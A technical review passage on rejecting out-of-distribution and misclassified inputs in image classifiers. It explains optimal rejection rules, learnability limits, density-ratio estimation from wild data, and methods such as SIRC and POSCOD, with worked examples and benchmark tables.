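Let u(x) be the true probability that an input x seen in deployment belongs to a class missing from the training data. Narasimhan and colleagues show that a classifier trained on that data gives each known class its true probability divided by 1 − u(x). The division preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two known classes, but u(x) cannot be recovered from the classifier's outputs.

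This is why an MSP threshold rejected the wrong photograph first in the earlier example, where the training data for a cat-and-dog classifier contained no foxes. The same happens with two photographs whose true probabilities for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 0.48, 0.02 and 0.50 for the first, and 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 for the second. The first has an MSP of 0.48/0.50, or 0.96, and the second has an MSP of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so the threshold rejects the second first even though the first is more likely to be a fox.

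To find the best rule, Narasimhan and colleagues give errors on ID inputs no weight (c_in + c_out = 1), which leaves only the detection of outliers. Let ρ be the share of all inputs that belong to the missing class. The best rule then rejects x when u(x) exceeds a fixed limit t, where

t/(1 − t) = (c_in/c_out) × ρ/(1 − ρ).

With equal costs, t equals ρ, so if a quarter of all inputs are foxes, the system should reject any photograph whose chance of showing a fox is above 0.25. Equivalently, the system rejects x when its MSP is at least q(x)/(1 − t), where q(x) is the highest true probability of any known class. Narasimhan and colleagues call this version the "precise opposite" of the usual MSP rule because it rejects high values.

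Reversing the MSP rule is not a remedy, because the cutoff q(x)/(1 − t) varies by input and ID data are not enough to compute it. The MSP equals q(x)/(1 − u(x)), so q(x) cancels and the comparison only tests u(x) against t. The table adds two more photographs and applies the rule with t = 0.25.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | MSP | Cutoff q(x)/(1 − t) | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
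| 1 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.64 | Reject |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.80 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.31 | Answer |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.35 | Reject |

A reversed rule would first reject photograph 3, which is almost certainly a cat. No fixed threshold on the MSP, in either direction, rejects photographs 1 and 4 while answering 2 and 3.

If errors also matter, photograph 2 is a poor one to answer because its e(x) is 0.37. With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2, the best rule for the joint task rejects the first two photographs. It scores them 0.63 and 0.29, so the one more likely to show a fox still ranks first.

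Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that, for any MSP threshold, there are true probabilities at which it makes the wrong decisions. They use the earlier case of equally likely known classes, in which the MSP never varies. If the threshold accepts that value, they make the missing class almost certain, and if it rejects the value, they make the missing class very unlikely. They treat t as fixed, although it depends on how common the missing class is. Mixing the two cases avoids this problem. Suppose the missing class has a probability of 0.99 at half of the inputs and 0.01 at the other half. With equal costs, the best rule rejects the first half and answers the second, which no MSP threshold can do. The largest logit, another common score, can also fail, because it contains no information about the outlier distribution either.

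Choosing a different score would therefore not remove the difficulty. The classifier would give the same output for true probabilities of 0.96, 0.04 and 0 as for those of photograph 1, and the same training data are compatible with both sets of probabilities.

### Why more in-distribution data does not help

More ID data would not solve the problem, as a small constructed example shows. Suppose ID inputs fall equally often into two groups, A and B, the classifier labels both perfectly, and the system must answer at least half of all ID inputs. Consider two possible worlds with the same ID data, where every outlier falls in group A in the first and in group B in the second. Within that group, the outliers are distributed just as the ID inputs are. The best system answers only inputs from group B in the first world and only inputs from group A in the second, so it accepts no outliers in either.

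The ID training data are the same in both worlds. A system trained on them answers share a of group A and share b of group B, where a + b must be at least 1. It accepts share a of the outliers in the first world and share b in the second, so it accepts at least half of them in one of the two worlds. If errors and accepted outliers have equal weight (α = 0.5), its loss in that world is at least 0.25 above the best achievable, even with unlimited training data.

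Franc and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for the version of the joint task with a minimum share k of answered ID inputs, using the standard framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε₁ for the loss, a tolerance ε₂ for any shortfall below k, and a permitted probability of failure δ. A set of candidate systems is PAC learnable if some algorithm can meet these requirements with a number of examples that depends only on the three values, whatever the ID and OOD distributions are. With ε₁ = 0.02, ε₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for instance, the algorithm must, at least 95% of the time, find a system whose loss is within 0.02 of the best and that answers at least a share k − 0.01 of ID inputs.

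According to the theorem, no set of candidates with at least two different rejection rules is PAC learnable if the algorithm sees only in-distribution examples. The theorem doesn't cover sets with a single rejection rule, because there is then nothing to learn about rejection and the task reduces to ordinary classification.

The proof builds on work by Fang and colleagues (2022), who studied OOD detection with a loss for each kind of outcome and proved that it is not PAC learnable from ID data alone. Fang's problem and the joint task each have an optimal rule that ranks inputs by e(x) plus a multiple of g(x). Franc and colleagues choose the losses in Fang's problem so that the multiple and the threshold match those in the joint task, giving both problems the same optimal strategy. They then show that a system within ε₁ and ε₂ of its targets in the joint task has an excess loss of at most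 ε₁ + αε₂ in Fang's problem. An algorithm that could learn the joint task from ID data alone would therefore also solve Fang's problem, which is impossible.

Franc and colleagues conclude that it is futile to try to build an efficient learner from ID data alone without assumptions about the distributions. This rules out a guarantee that holds for every pair of distributions, but a detector in use faces only some of them and may do well on those. The theorem also applies only to learning g(x). ID data are still enough to train the classifier, estimate e(x) and set the threshold that answers a share k of ID inputs.

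An assumption about the outliers can fill that gap. For example, if they are spread evenly over a bounded space of inputs, their density is constant and g(x) is proportional to one over the ID density, which a designer can estimate from ID data. The face recognition method of Erlygin and colleagues uses such an assumption, with unknown identities spread evenly on a sphere. Many detectors rely on less explicit assumptions. A score based on the size of a network's internal features, for instance, works only if outliers produce smaller features than ID inputs. Such assumptions can be wrong without any sign in the training data. In the case above, if groups A and B had the same ID density, assuming an even spread of outliers would give both the same g(x), even though all the outliers are in one group.

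### How accurate the estimates have to be

The plug-in rule puts estimates of e(x) and g(x) into the formula for the best rule. The simplest version, which Narasimhan and colleagues call black-box, uses two existing scores and requires no new training. It uses one minus the MSP in place of e(x), and an OOD score computed from ID data alone in place of 1/g(x).

An OOD score can be excellent for detection and still be unsuitable for the combined formula. Detection depends only on how the score ranks inputs, but the formula adds the score to another number, so its scale matters too. Input D from the earlier worked example has e(x) = 0.08 and g(x) = 0.3. With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2, its combined score is 0.116, so the system should reject it. If a detector outputs the square of g(x) instead, it ranks all inputs the same way and has the same AUROC, but D's combined score falls to 0.074 and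 the system answers. A high AUROC on an OOD benchmark is therefore no evidence that a score can replace the density ratio.

Narasimhan and colleagues bound the loss that inaccurate estimates can cause. The plug-in system's total loss exceeds that of the best rule by at most four times the sum of two average errors:

- the error in the class probabilities, added up over all classes
- the error in 1/(1 + g(x)), which is the probability that x is an ID input when half of all inputs are outliers.

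Both averages are over an equal mix of ID inputs and outliers. The bound shows that the plug-in rule approaches the best rule as the two estimates improve, but it is loose. With c_in = 0.1, a system that rejects everything has a loss of 0.1, so the bound improves on this only if the two average errors add up to less than 0.025. The theorem of Franc and colleagues further limits the black-box version, because without assumptions no amount of ID data can make the second error small.

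### Learning the density ratio from wild data

Wild data are unlabelled inputs collected from a deployed system, an unknown mixture of ID inputs and outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues proposed training OOD detectors on them in 2022. They are easy to collect because the system can record what it receives. They also make it possible to distinguish the two worlds in the earlier case. If 10% of the wild inputs are ID, group A makes up 95% of the wild inputs in the first world and 5% in the second.

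Narasimhan and colleagues start from the easier situation in which the designer has a clean sample of outliers. They train a network with two outputs, the usual logits f(x) and a single number s(x) that should be high for ID inputs and low for outliers. The training loss is the sum of three averages:

- over labelled ID inputs, minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct label
- over ID inputs, log(1 + e^(−s(x)))
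- over outliers, log(1 + e^(s(x))).

The first term trains the classifier, and the other two train s(x) to tell the two kinds of input apart. At a single input x, those two terms contribute P(x) log(1 + e^(−s)) + Q(x) log(1 + e^s), which is smallest when e^s = P(x)/Q(x). The trained network therefore gives the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) as g(x) = e^(−s(x)). For example, if s(x) is 0.69, g(x) is about 0.5.

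Narasimhan and colleagues call this loss decoupled because no term contains both outputs, although f and s may share the network's earlier layers. They adapted it from an OOD detection method by Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022), which rejects based only on the ID-versus-OOD output and so ignores the classifier's confidence in its label. They also describe a coupled loss, in which "reject" is an extra class that competes with the labels. The coupled loss contains c_in and c_out, so changing the costs requires retraining. With the decoupled loss, the system uses the costs only when it combines the two estimates.

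The accuracy of the estimates depends on how close training comes to the lowest possible loss. The average error in 1/(1 + g(x)) is at most the square root of half the excess loss on the ID-versus-OOD task. An excess of 0.02 guarantees an average error of no more than 0.1, and guaranteeing 0.025 would require an excess sixteen times smaller. Narasimhan and colleagues also give a finite-sample version, in which the errors shrink as the samples grow, except for a remainder due to what the chosen network cannot represent. That version assumes a clean sample of outliers, so it does not cover the extra step that wild data require.

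#### Removing the ID share

If wild inputs take the place of the outliers in the third term, e^(−s(x)) no longer estimates g(x). It estimates m(x), the density of x in the wild data divided by its ID density. Let π be the ID share of the wild data. The wild density is πP(x) + (1 − π)Q(x), and dividing it by P(x) gives m(x) = π + (1 − π)g(x). Solving for the density ratio gives

g(x) = (m(x) − π)/(1 − π).

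If m(x) = 0.55 and π = 0.1, for example, g(x) is 0.45/0.9, or 0.5.

A system that skipped this correction and used m(x) in place of g(x) would still have a linear rule. The added constant π would only move the threshold, but the weight on the outlier score g(x) would be multiplied by 1 − π. This change is small when π = 0.1, but when π = 0.9 the outlier score would have only a tenth of its intended influence.

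A high ID share also makes the correction sensitive to errors in m(x). At π = 0.9, m(x) is 0.90 when g(x) = 0 and 0.95 when g(x) = 0.5, so an error of 0.02 in m(x) becomes an error of 0.2 in g(x). Wild data collected by a system that rarely encounters outliers will have this high ID share.

OOD detection can avoid the problem. Katz-Samuels and colleagues fix the share of ID inputs that the system may reject, then minimise the share of wild inputs that it answers. If the system rejects exactly 5% of ID inputs, it answers a share 0.95π + (1 − π)Q(r(x) = 0) of the wild data. The first term is constant, so minimising the total also minimises the share of outliers answered, and this does not require knowing π. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that wild data cannot stand in for outliers in this way under their budget, which limits total rejections without fixing how many are ID inputs.

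#### Estimating the ID share

To estimate π, Narasimhan and colleagues need a set of inputs that could not be outliers, meaning that Q(x) = 0 at each of them. At such an input g(x) is zero and m(x) equals π, so the average of e^(−s(x)) over the set is an estimate of π. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the set might consist of photographs that clearly show one or the other. The complete procedure has five steps:

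1. Train f and s on labelled ID inputs and wild inputs with the decoupled loss.
2. Convert the logits f(x) into class probabilities with the softmax function.
3. Estimate π from the inputs that are certain to be ID.
4. Compute g(x) from s(x) and π.
5. Put the estimates into the best rule and adjust the price λ of a rejection until the system keeps to its budget.

The designer trains the network only once, because trying different values of λ merely recombines the same estimates.

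Narasimhan and colleagues consider the requirement in the third step easy to meet, and in their experiments they use a random 5% of the ID test set. A random ID sample is safe only if outliers never fall where ID inputs do. Averaged over ID inputs, m(x) equals π plus (1 − π) times the share of outliers that fall in regions where ID inputs also occur. If π is 0.1 and half of the outliers lie in such regions, the average is 0.55. The designer would then take π to be 0.55, and the input with m(x) = 0.55 would get a density ratio of 0 instead of 0.5. As a result, the designer would miss the outliers that resemble ID inputs. Selecting clear ID examples by hand would reduce this error.

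Even accurate estimates describe only the outliers in the wild data. If later outliers come from another distribution, the learned g(x) may be wrong for them. Narasimhan and colleagues suspect this mismatch is the reason when their black-box version does better in tests.

### POSCOD and the corrected sigmoid

Franc and colleagues propose POSCOD, a method that needs no set of certain ID inputs. It pools the ID training inputs with the wild inputs, labels each with its source and trains a model to predict the source. The usual model for this task is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^z), where z is a weighted sum of the network's features. Its output can get as close to 1 as needed to fit the data.

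That is the wrong shape for wild data. Suppose the two samples are equal in size and half of the wild inputs are ID. Even an input that no outlier could resemble then has only a two-thirds chance of coming from the ID sample, because for every two such inputs there the wild sample contains one. In general, with samples of equal size, the probability that x comes from the ID sample is

1/[1 + π + (1 − π)g(x)],

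which can never exceed 1/(1 + π). Franc and colleagues therefore use a corrected sigmoid, 1/(1 + |a| + e^z), and fit the number a together with the feature weights. With samples of equal size, a is an estimate of π. (For other sizes, a simple formula converts one into the other.) The term e^z estimates (1 − π)g(x), so dividing it by 1 − π gives the density ratio.

POSCOD trains the classifier separately, in the usual way, and puts both estimates into the best rule for a system that must answer at least a share k of ID inputs. It uses ID data to set the threshold that meets this minimum. The best rule under this constraint does not depend on the share of outliers, so that share may differ between the wild data and later use.

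Instead of the set of inputs certain to be ID, the method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the corrected sigmoid fits the data. Franc and colleagues prove that the fit is exact if the features of ID inputs and of outliers have normal distributions with different means and the same covariance, like two bell-shaped clouds of the same size and orientation. The sigmoid may also fit other distributions well enough, and they recommend checking this for each dataset.

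The second assumption is that the outlier distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the ID distribution. Suppose a fifth of the inputs the designer regards as outliers are distributed exactly like ID inputs. An equal mixture of ID inputs and these outliers is then identical to a mixture of 60% ID inputs and 40% outliers drawn only from the other four-fifths, so no method could tell from the data which value of π is correct. Franc and colleagues expect real outliers to usually meet this condition.

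They criticise the earlier use of a standard sigmoid, including by Narasimhan and colleagues, because it suits only a clean sample of outliers and does not estimate the share of outliers in the wild data. The first objection matters most when the model is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in POSCOD, because such a sum has no natural floor at π. A network that also trains its earlier layers could in principle learn the floor. The second objection is true of the sigmoid itself, but Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the share in the separate step described above.

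### Abstaining when the test inputs are available

The methods above use wild data to estimate a density ratio. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) uses unlabelled inputs without estimating any density. Its algorithm is transductive, meaning it receives the unlabelled test inputs together with the labelled training data. The loss is c for each abstention and 1 for each wrong answer, and the test inputs may come from any distribution.

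The algorithm first trains a classifier h that fits every training label. It then considers all the other classifiers of the same type that also do, since any of them could be the true one. For a given choice of abstentions, the worst case is the candidate that disagrees with h on the most answered test inputs. The algorithm chooses the abstentions, which may be random, to minimize the worst-case total loss. Everything in this calculation is known, because the training data determine the candidates and the test inputs are available.

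Simply abstaining wherever the candidates disagree about the label can reject far too many inputs. Suppose c is 0.3 and there are ten test inputs. On each input, one candidate disagrees with h, but no candidate disagrees with h on more than one input. The simple policy rejects all ten, for an average loss of 0.3. Answering all ten with h leads to at most one error, or an average loss of at most 0.1, so Kalai and Kanade's algorithm answers. If a single candidate disagreed with h on all ten, answering would risk an average loss of 1, and the algorithm would abstain.

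To find the worst case, the algorithm trains another classifier on many copies of the training data, plus the answered test inputs with h's labels flipped. This classifier still fits the training data but disagrees with h on nearly as many of those test inputs as possible. The theory assumes a training procedure that always finds the best fit, which is computationally infeasible for many simple types of classifier. Neural networks could be used instead, but without the guarantee. To handle an input that arrives later, the system substitutes it for one of the test inputs and reruns the whole calculation.

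For two classes, Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss per test input is at most

c × D + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

Here n is the number of training inputs and also the number of test inputs, and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. D is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With c = 0.3, D = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, each term is about 0.03. The first term is the loss from abstaining on a tenth of the inputs if the algorithm were told exactly which ones were unfamiliar, so it loses essentially nothing more by having to find them itself.

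The distance D can overstate the problem. If training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and test inputs between 0 and 0.5, D is 0.5, even though the training data cover every kind of test input. No region is more than twice as common in the test data as in the training data, so the classifier's error rate can at most double. Kalai and Kanade give a tighter bound by counting abstention only where the test density exceeds a chosen multiple of the training density.

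Their work extends an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues (2020), who proved that guarantees of this kind require unlabelled test inputs. That earlier work separately limits the error rate on test inputs and the rejection rate on inputs from the training distribution. Limits of that form cannot shrink faster than the square root of d/n, while the combined loss shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. If d/n is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, which is a hundred times larger. In this setting, assigning a single loss to abstaining therefore permits a stronger guarantee than setting two separate limits.

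The guarantee for classification depends on one strong assumption, that a single classifier of the chosen type labels every training and test input correctly. This excludes the blurred animal, whose picture does not determine its label, and the aeroplane, for which neither label is correct. It allows a cat photographed in snow when every training photograph was taken indoors. For that photograph, a correct answer has no penalty and rejection has a penalty of c. If the joint objective of Narasimhan and colleagues counted the photograph as an outlier, it would instead penalize any answer and leave rejection unpenalized.

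## Image experiments: single scores, combined scores and two thresholds

The best rule for the joint task adds e(x) to a multiple of g(x), but a working system can only estimate both terms. Four studies published between 2022 and 2026 measured how much a second score helps when these estimates are rough. All four tested classifiers of photographs and used the MSP as the baseline.

### Why a better outlier detector can make a worse system

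By 2022, researchers had proposed many scores that separate outliers from ID inputs better than the MSP does. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested whether these scores help when the system should also reject misclassified ID images. Mostly they did not, because the two tasks group the test images differently. OOD detection separates outliers from all ID images, whereas the joint task groups misclassified ID images with the outliers and separates both from correctly classified ID images.

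A detector can therefore improve at OOD detection by giving outliers lower scores, which helps with both tasks. It can also improve by giving misclassified ID images higher scores, which reduces false alarms but leads the system to answer more images wrongly.

The energy score, a popular alternative to the MSP, shows how this can happen. It is the logarithm of the sum of *e* to the power of each logit, so it is high whenever at least one logit is high. In the cat-and-dog example, the aeroplane's logits of 1 and −2 give an energy of 1.05, while logits of 11 and 8 give 11.05, although the MSP is 0.95 in both cases. The energy score thus reflects the strength of the evidence, which the MSP does not. But logits of 11 and 10.8 give an even higher energy, 11.60, although the classifier assigns similar probabilities to cat and dog.

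Xia and Bouganis trained three convolutional networks, five times each, on ImageNet-200, which contains 200 classes of ImageNet photographs. Their nine sets of outliers ranged from other, semantically similar ImageNet classes to microscope images of tissue and random noise. The table gives results for one network, ResNet-50, which mislabels 19% of ID images. In each row, the threshold is set so that the system accepts 95% of the correctly labelled ID images, and the columns show how many errors and outliers it also accepts. The L1 norm is the total size of the network's final features. The residual is the part of those features outside the directions in which ID features mainly vary. ViM combines the residual with the energy score, and GradNorm multiplies the L1 norm by a softmax-based score.

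| Score | Errors still answered | Outliers still answered (mean of nine sets) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| GradNorm | 88% | 44% |
| L1 norm | 95% | 59% |
| Residual | 96% | 79% |
| SIRC, MSP with L1 norm | 53% | 40% |
| SIRC, MSP with residual | 52% | 35% |

The energy score accepts fewer outliers than the MSP but many more errors. The L1 norm and the residual accept errors about as often as correct answers, so they contain almost no information about which labels are wrong. This is unsurprising, because both measure the features without using the part of the network that chooses a label.

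Whether the energy score is worth using depends on how common outliers are. For separating correct answers from errors, its AUROC is 82%, compared with 90% for the MSP. For separating correct answers from outliers, the energy score has an AUROC of 92% and the MSP 91%. The AUROC for rejecting both kinds is an average of the two, weighted by the number of errors and outliers. With a 19% error rate, the energy score beats the MSP on this measure only if more than about 60% of all inputs are outliers.

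The dedicated detectors' performance also varied considerably between datasets. ViM let through 0.3% of the noise images, compared with 57% for the MSP. But on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, ViM let through 57%, compared with 33% for the MSP.

### How SIRC combines two scores

Xia and Bouganis responded with SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination, which appears in the last two rows of the table. It is one rule in the sense of two scores, one formula and one threshold. The first score should separate right from wrong labels, and the second, s(x), should be low for outliers. With the MSP as the first score, SIRC rejects x when

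(1 − MSP) × (1 + e^(−b(s(x) − a))) > t.

The first factor is the estimated error probability, and the second raises it when s(x) is unusually low. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the mean of s(x) on ID data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation, so both settings require only ID data.

For an input with an average s(x), the second factor is 1.05, so the rule is almost an ordinary MSP threshold. The factor is 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and about 21 at six. Suppose the blurred animal has an MSP of 0.55 and an average s(x), the aeroplane has an MSP of 0.95 and an s(x) six standard deviations below the mean, and a clear photograph of a cat has an MSP of 0.95 and an average s(x). Their combined scores are about 0.47, 1.05 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.2 therefore rejects the blurred animal and the aeroplane and accepts the cat. No threshold on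 the MSP alone could do this, because the aeroplane and the cat have the same MSP.

Multiplication has a drawback when the classifier is extremely confident. If the aeroplane had an MSP of 0.9999, a second factor of 21 would raise its score only to 0.002, and the system would answer. The second factor would have to reach 2,000 before the system rejected the image. Under the additive rule, a high enough g(x) leads to rejection whatever the MSP.

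In the 2022 tests, SIRC with the residual reduced the share of outliers answered from 43% to 35% without increasing the share of errors answered. It accepted about as many outliers as the energy score did, but far fewer errors. Replacing the MSP with the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which depends on every label's probability, reduced the share of outliers answered to 30%, with 54% of errors answered.

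More than four fifths of the average gain from adding the residual to the MSP came from two datasets, random noise (where the share fell from 57% to 11%) and close-up textures (from 37% to 20%). On the near-OOD set of related ImageNet classes, the share stayed at 60%.

SIRC does little harm when the second score is useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, a threshold on the residual alone accepted nearly every outlier. Combining the residual with the entropy through SIRC changed the share of outliers accepted by less than one percentage point compared with the entropy alone. ViM, which adds the residual directly to the energy score, accepted 45% of them, compared with 14% for the energy score alone. In SIRC, a second score within its normal range for ID data hardly affects the result, so if the outliers also fall in that range, the first score largely determines which ones are accepted.

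Xia and Bouganis also argued that a simple sum, with a straight boundary between accepted and rejected inputs, must lose some ability to separate right from wrong labels. This does not contradict the theorem that the additive form is best, because the theorem applies to a straight line in e(x) and g(x), and neither the L1 norm nor the residual is a density ratio. For example, if g(x) rises steeply as the residual score falls, a boundary that is straight in g(x) is curved when plotted against that score.

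Xia and Bouganis (2024) extended this work in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, adding a score based on the distance to nearby training images. Again, no second score helped on every dataset, and different scores suited different outliers. They therefore built SIRC+, which combines several second scores, and reported better and more consistent results.

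### A good formula with a poor density ratio

In 2024, Narasimhan and colleagues compared their additive plug-in rule with SIRC, using the same second scores for both. The black-box version of their rule replaced g(x) with one divided by the L1 or residual score.

The first tests used a ResNet-56 network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and averaged results over five runs. Half of the test images were outliers. The tests measured the area under the curve of average loss per answered image against the share of images rejected, counting 0.25 for a wrong label and 0.75 for an outlier. If a system rejected images at random, half of those it answered would be outliers and the area would be at least 0.375. Even with perfect classification and detection, the area would be about 0.115, because a system that rejects fewer than half of the images must answer some outliers.

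The last two columns of the table show results for the version that learns g(x) from wild data. In the first, 90% of the wild images were outliers, drawn from a general collection of 300,000 random images. In the second, only 10% were outliers, but they came from the same dataset as the test outliers.

| Outliers in the test | MSP | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, wild data with random images | Plug-in, wild data with the test's kind of outlier |
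|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.289 | 0.221 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.199 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.323 | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.209 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.321 | 0.187 | 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.218 |

On all five sets, the plug-in rule with the residual has a smaller area than SIRC with the same score. On house numbers, it reduces the MSP's area by a third. The same formula gives a much smaller gain on Places.

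Wild data helped most when their outliers matched those in the test set. The rule trained on wild data has the smallest area on four of the five sets, counting the better of the last two columns, but a mismatch can increase the area. When the wild outliers came from another collection, OpenImages, the area was 0.182 on Places and 0.315 on house numbers. The second figure is worse than the MSP's, although the method used more data than the MSP.

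The ImageNet results show more clearly that the additive rule depends on its second score. Narasimhan and colleagues used a pre-trained BiT ResNet-101 and no outliers for training. The plug-in rule with the residual had a smaller area than the matching SIRC on five of eight outlier sets. On photographs of celebrities' faces, for instance, its area was 0.145, compared with 0.178 for SIRC and 0.241 for the MSP. On the other three sets, the plug-in rule was worse than both SIRC and the MSP. On textures, its area was 0.252, compared with 0.219 for SIRC and 0.220 for the MSP.

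With the L1 norm, the plug-in rule was worse than the MSP on all eight sets. The gap was largest on the faces, where the plug-in rule scored 0.337 and the MSP 0.241. Yet in the CIFAR-100 tests, the same pairing was better than the MSP on every outlier set. The formula had not changed, so the difference must come from how well one divided by the L1 norm approximated the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the weak results to second scores that detect these outliers poorly.

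The damage arises because the additive rule uses its estimate of g(x) without adjusting for how accurate that estimate is. Suppose the rule scores inputs by e(x) + g(x), and two ID images have error probabilities e(x) of 0.05 and 0.25. If their estimated density ratios g(x) are 0.4 and 0.1, their scores are 0.45 and 0.35, so the system rejects the first image before the second. That order is right if the estimates are accurate, but if they are unrelated to real outliers, adding them only makes the system favor answering the image that is five times as likely to be misclassified.

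SIRC would keep these two images in the right order if both second scores were within one standard deviation of the ID mean. The second factor would then lie between 1.02 and 1.14, too narrow a range to offset a fivefold difference in error probability. On ImageNet, SIRC with the L1 norm therefore stayed within 0.012 of the MSP on every set. So the choice between the two formulas depends on how much an engineer can trust the estimate of g(x), including its scale.

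### Learning the ratio from the outliers themselves

Franc and colleagues improved the estimate rather than the formula. Their 2024 experiments used up to half of each OOD dataset for training and the rest for testing. This gives their method, POSCOD, an important advantage over the black-box rules, because it is trained on the same kind of images it must reject.

The table shows results with ImageNet as the ID data and a ResNet-50 classifier. The unlabelled training mixture was half ID images and half outliers. The measure is the average of the error rate among answered ID images and the share of outliers answered, both as percentages. This is then averaged over all required shares of answered ID images. SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets. ReAct is an outlier score that limits unusually large features before the network computes its logits.

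| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| SIRC, MSP with GradNorm | 17.0 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Sum, MSP with ReAct | 17.9 | 13.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Learned density ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC, MSP with learned ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| POSCOD (sum, MSP with learned ratio) | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

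On SSB-hard, neither the MSP nor the learned ratio does well alone, but their sum has less than half the risk of either. The MSP accepts too many outliers, and the ratio does not help reject ID images that the classifier mislabels. This is the strongest experimental support for combining the two scores, and it includes near-OOD data, where scores that don't require outliers add very little.

The additive rule has no consistent advantage with those ordinary scores. SIRC with GradNorm has a lower risk than the additive rule with ReAct on the two near-OOD sets and a higher risk on the other three. Franc and colleagues therefore claim that the additive rule is the best method only when the estimates of e(x) and g(x) are reasonable.

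They also separated the effect of the formula from the effect of its settings. They learned the ratio from clean outliers, then adjusted each formula's parameters on the test data to find the best result each could reach. On SSB-hard, moving from standard to adjusted settings lowered the risk from 13.2% to 6.6% for SIRC and from 6.1% to 5.9% for the sum. Most of SIRC's disadvantage on that set therefore came from its standard settings, which were designed for feature scores and probably suit a density ratio badly. On textures, the adjusted SIRC still had a clearly higher risk than the adjusted sum, at 7.5% compared with 4.2%. On NINCO, SIRC's risk was very slightly lower, at 6.61% compared with 6.67%. This is consistent with the theorem, because the learned ratio only approximates g(x).

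POSCOD uses a corrected sigmoid to allow for ID images in the unlabelled mixture. Replacing it with a standard sigmoid raised the risk of the sum from 6.4% to 7.3% on SSB-hard and from 4.2% to 5.2% on iNaturalist. But when the ratio was used alone, the standard sigmoid gave slightly better results on all five sets. The correction seems to have improved the scale of the estimate more than its ranking, and the scale matters only when a formula adds the estimate to another score.

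Small differences in these results may not be reliable. The sum had a lower risk on four of the five sets when Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from the mixture than when they learned it from clean outliers, even though clean outliers should have made the task easier. The difference was 0.9 percentage points on OpenImage-O and 0.6 on NINCO. The gap between POSCOD and the ordinary scores is several times larger.

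### Two thresholds and a measure that cannot get worse

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (March 2026), Yang Li and colleagues retested the MSP, SIRC and the black-box plug-in rule and compared them with systems that set a threshold on each of two scores. They used a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B, a newer kind of network called a transformer, for ImageNet.

Their risk is the share of answers that are wrong, counting every answered outlier as wrong. Coverage is the share of ID images answered. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. The rows with two thresholds give a variant, double-scoring AURC (DS-AURC). In those rows, KNN measures the distance to nearby training images, and MDS measures the distance to the typical features of each class.

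| Rule | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.59 | 368.07 | 241.44 | 98.15 |
| SIRC, MSP with residual | 198.86 | 354.72 | 245.16 | 102.87 |
| Plug-in, residual | 199.30 | 357.43 | 245.49 | 102.55 |
| Two thresholds, MSP and MSP | 202.38 | 367.56 | 241.35 | 98.13 |
| Two thresholds, MSP and ViM | 198.39 | 321.09 | 231.73 | 81.86 |
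| Two thresholds, MSP and KNN | 197.30 | 334.68 | 229.33 | 79.05 |
| Two thresholds, MSP and MDS | 201.78 | 355.07 | 226.20 | 77.30 |

The combined scores performed much worse here than in the earlier studies. On CIFAR-100, SIRC and the plug-in rule had AURCs 2% to 4% lower than the MSP's. On ImageNet, both were worse than the MSP. Of the single-threshold rules that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet, none had a lower AURC than the MSP on near-OOD data, and only one did on far-OOD data.

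The figures for two thresholds look better, particularly for far-OOD data, but they are not calculated in the same way as those for a single threshold. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage. For example, a strict confidence threshold with a lenient outlier threshold may accept as many ID images as a lenient confidence threshold with a strict outlier threshold. At each level of coverage, DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk on the test data, and it then averages the results.

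DS-F1, the companion measure, also depends on a search of the test data, because it is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on that data. F1 combines precision, the share of answers that are correct, with recall, which here means the share of all ID images that the system answers correctly. Suppose a test contains 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers. The system answers 900 images, of which 700 are correctly labelled ID images, 50 are mislabelled ID images and 150 are outliers. Precision is 700/900, or 78%, and recall is 700/1,000, or 70%. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which is 74%.

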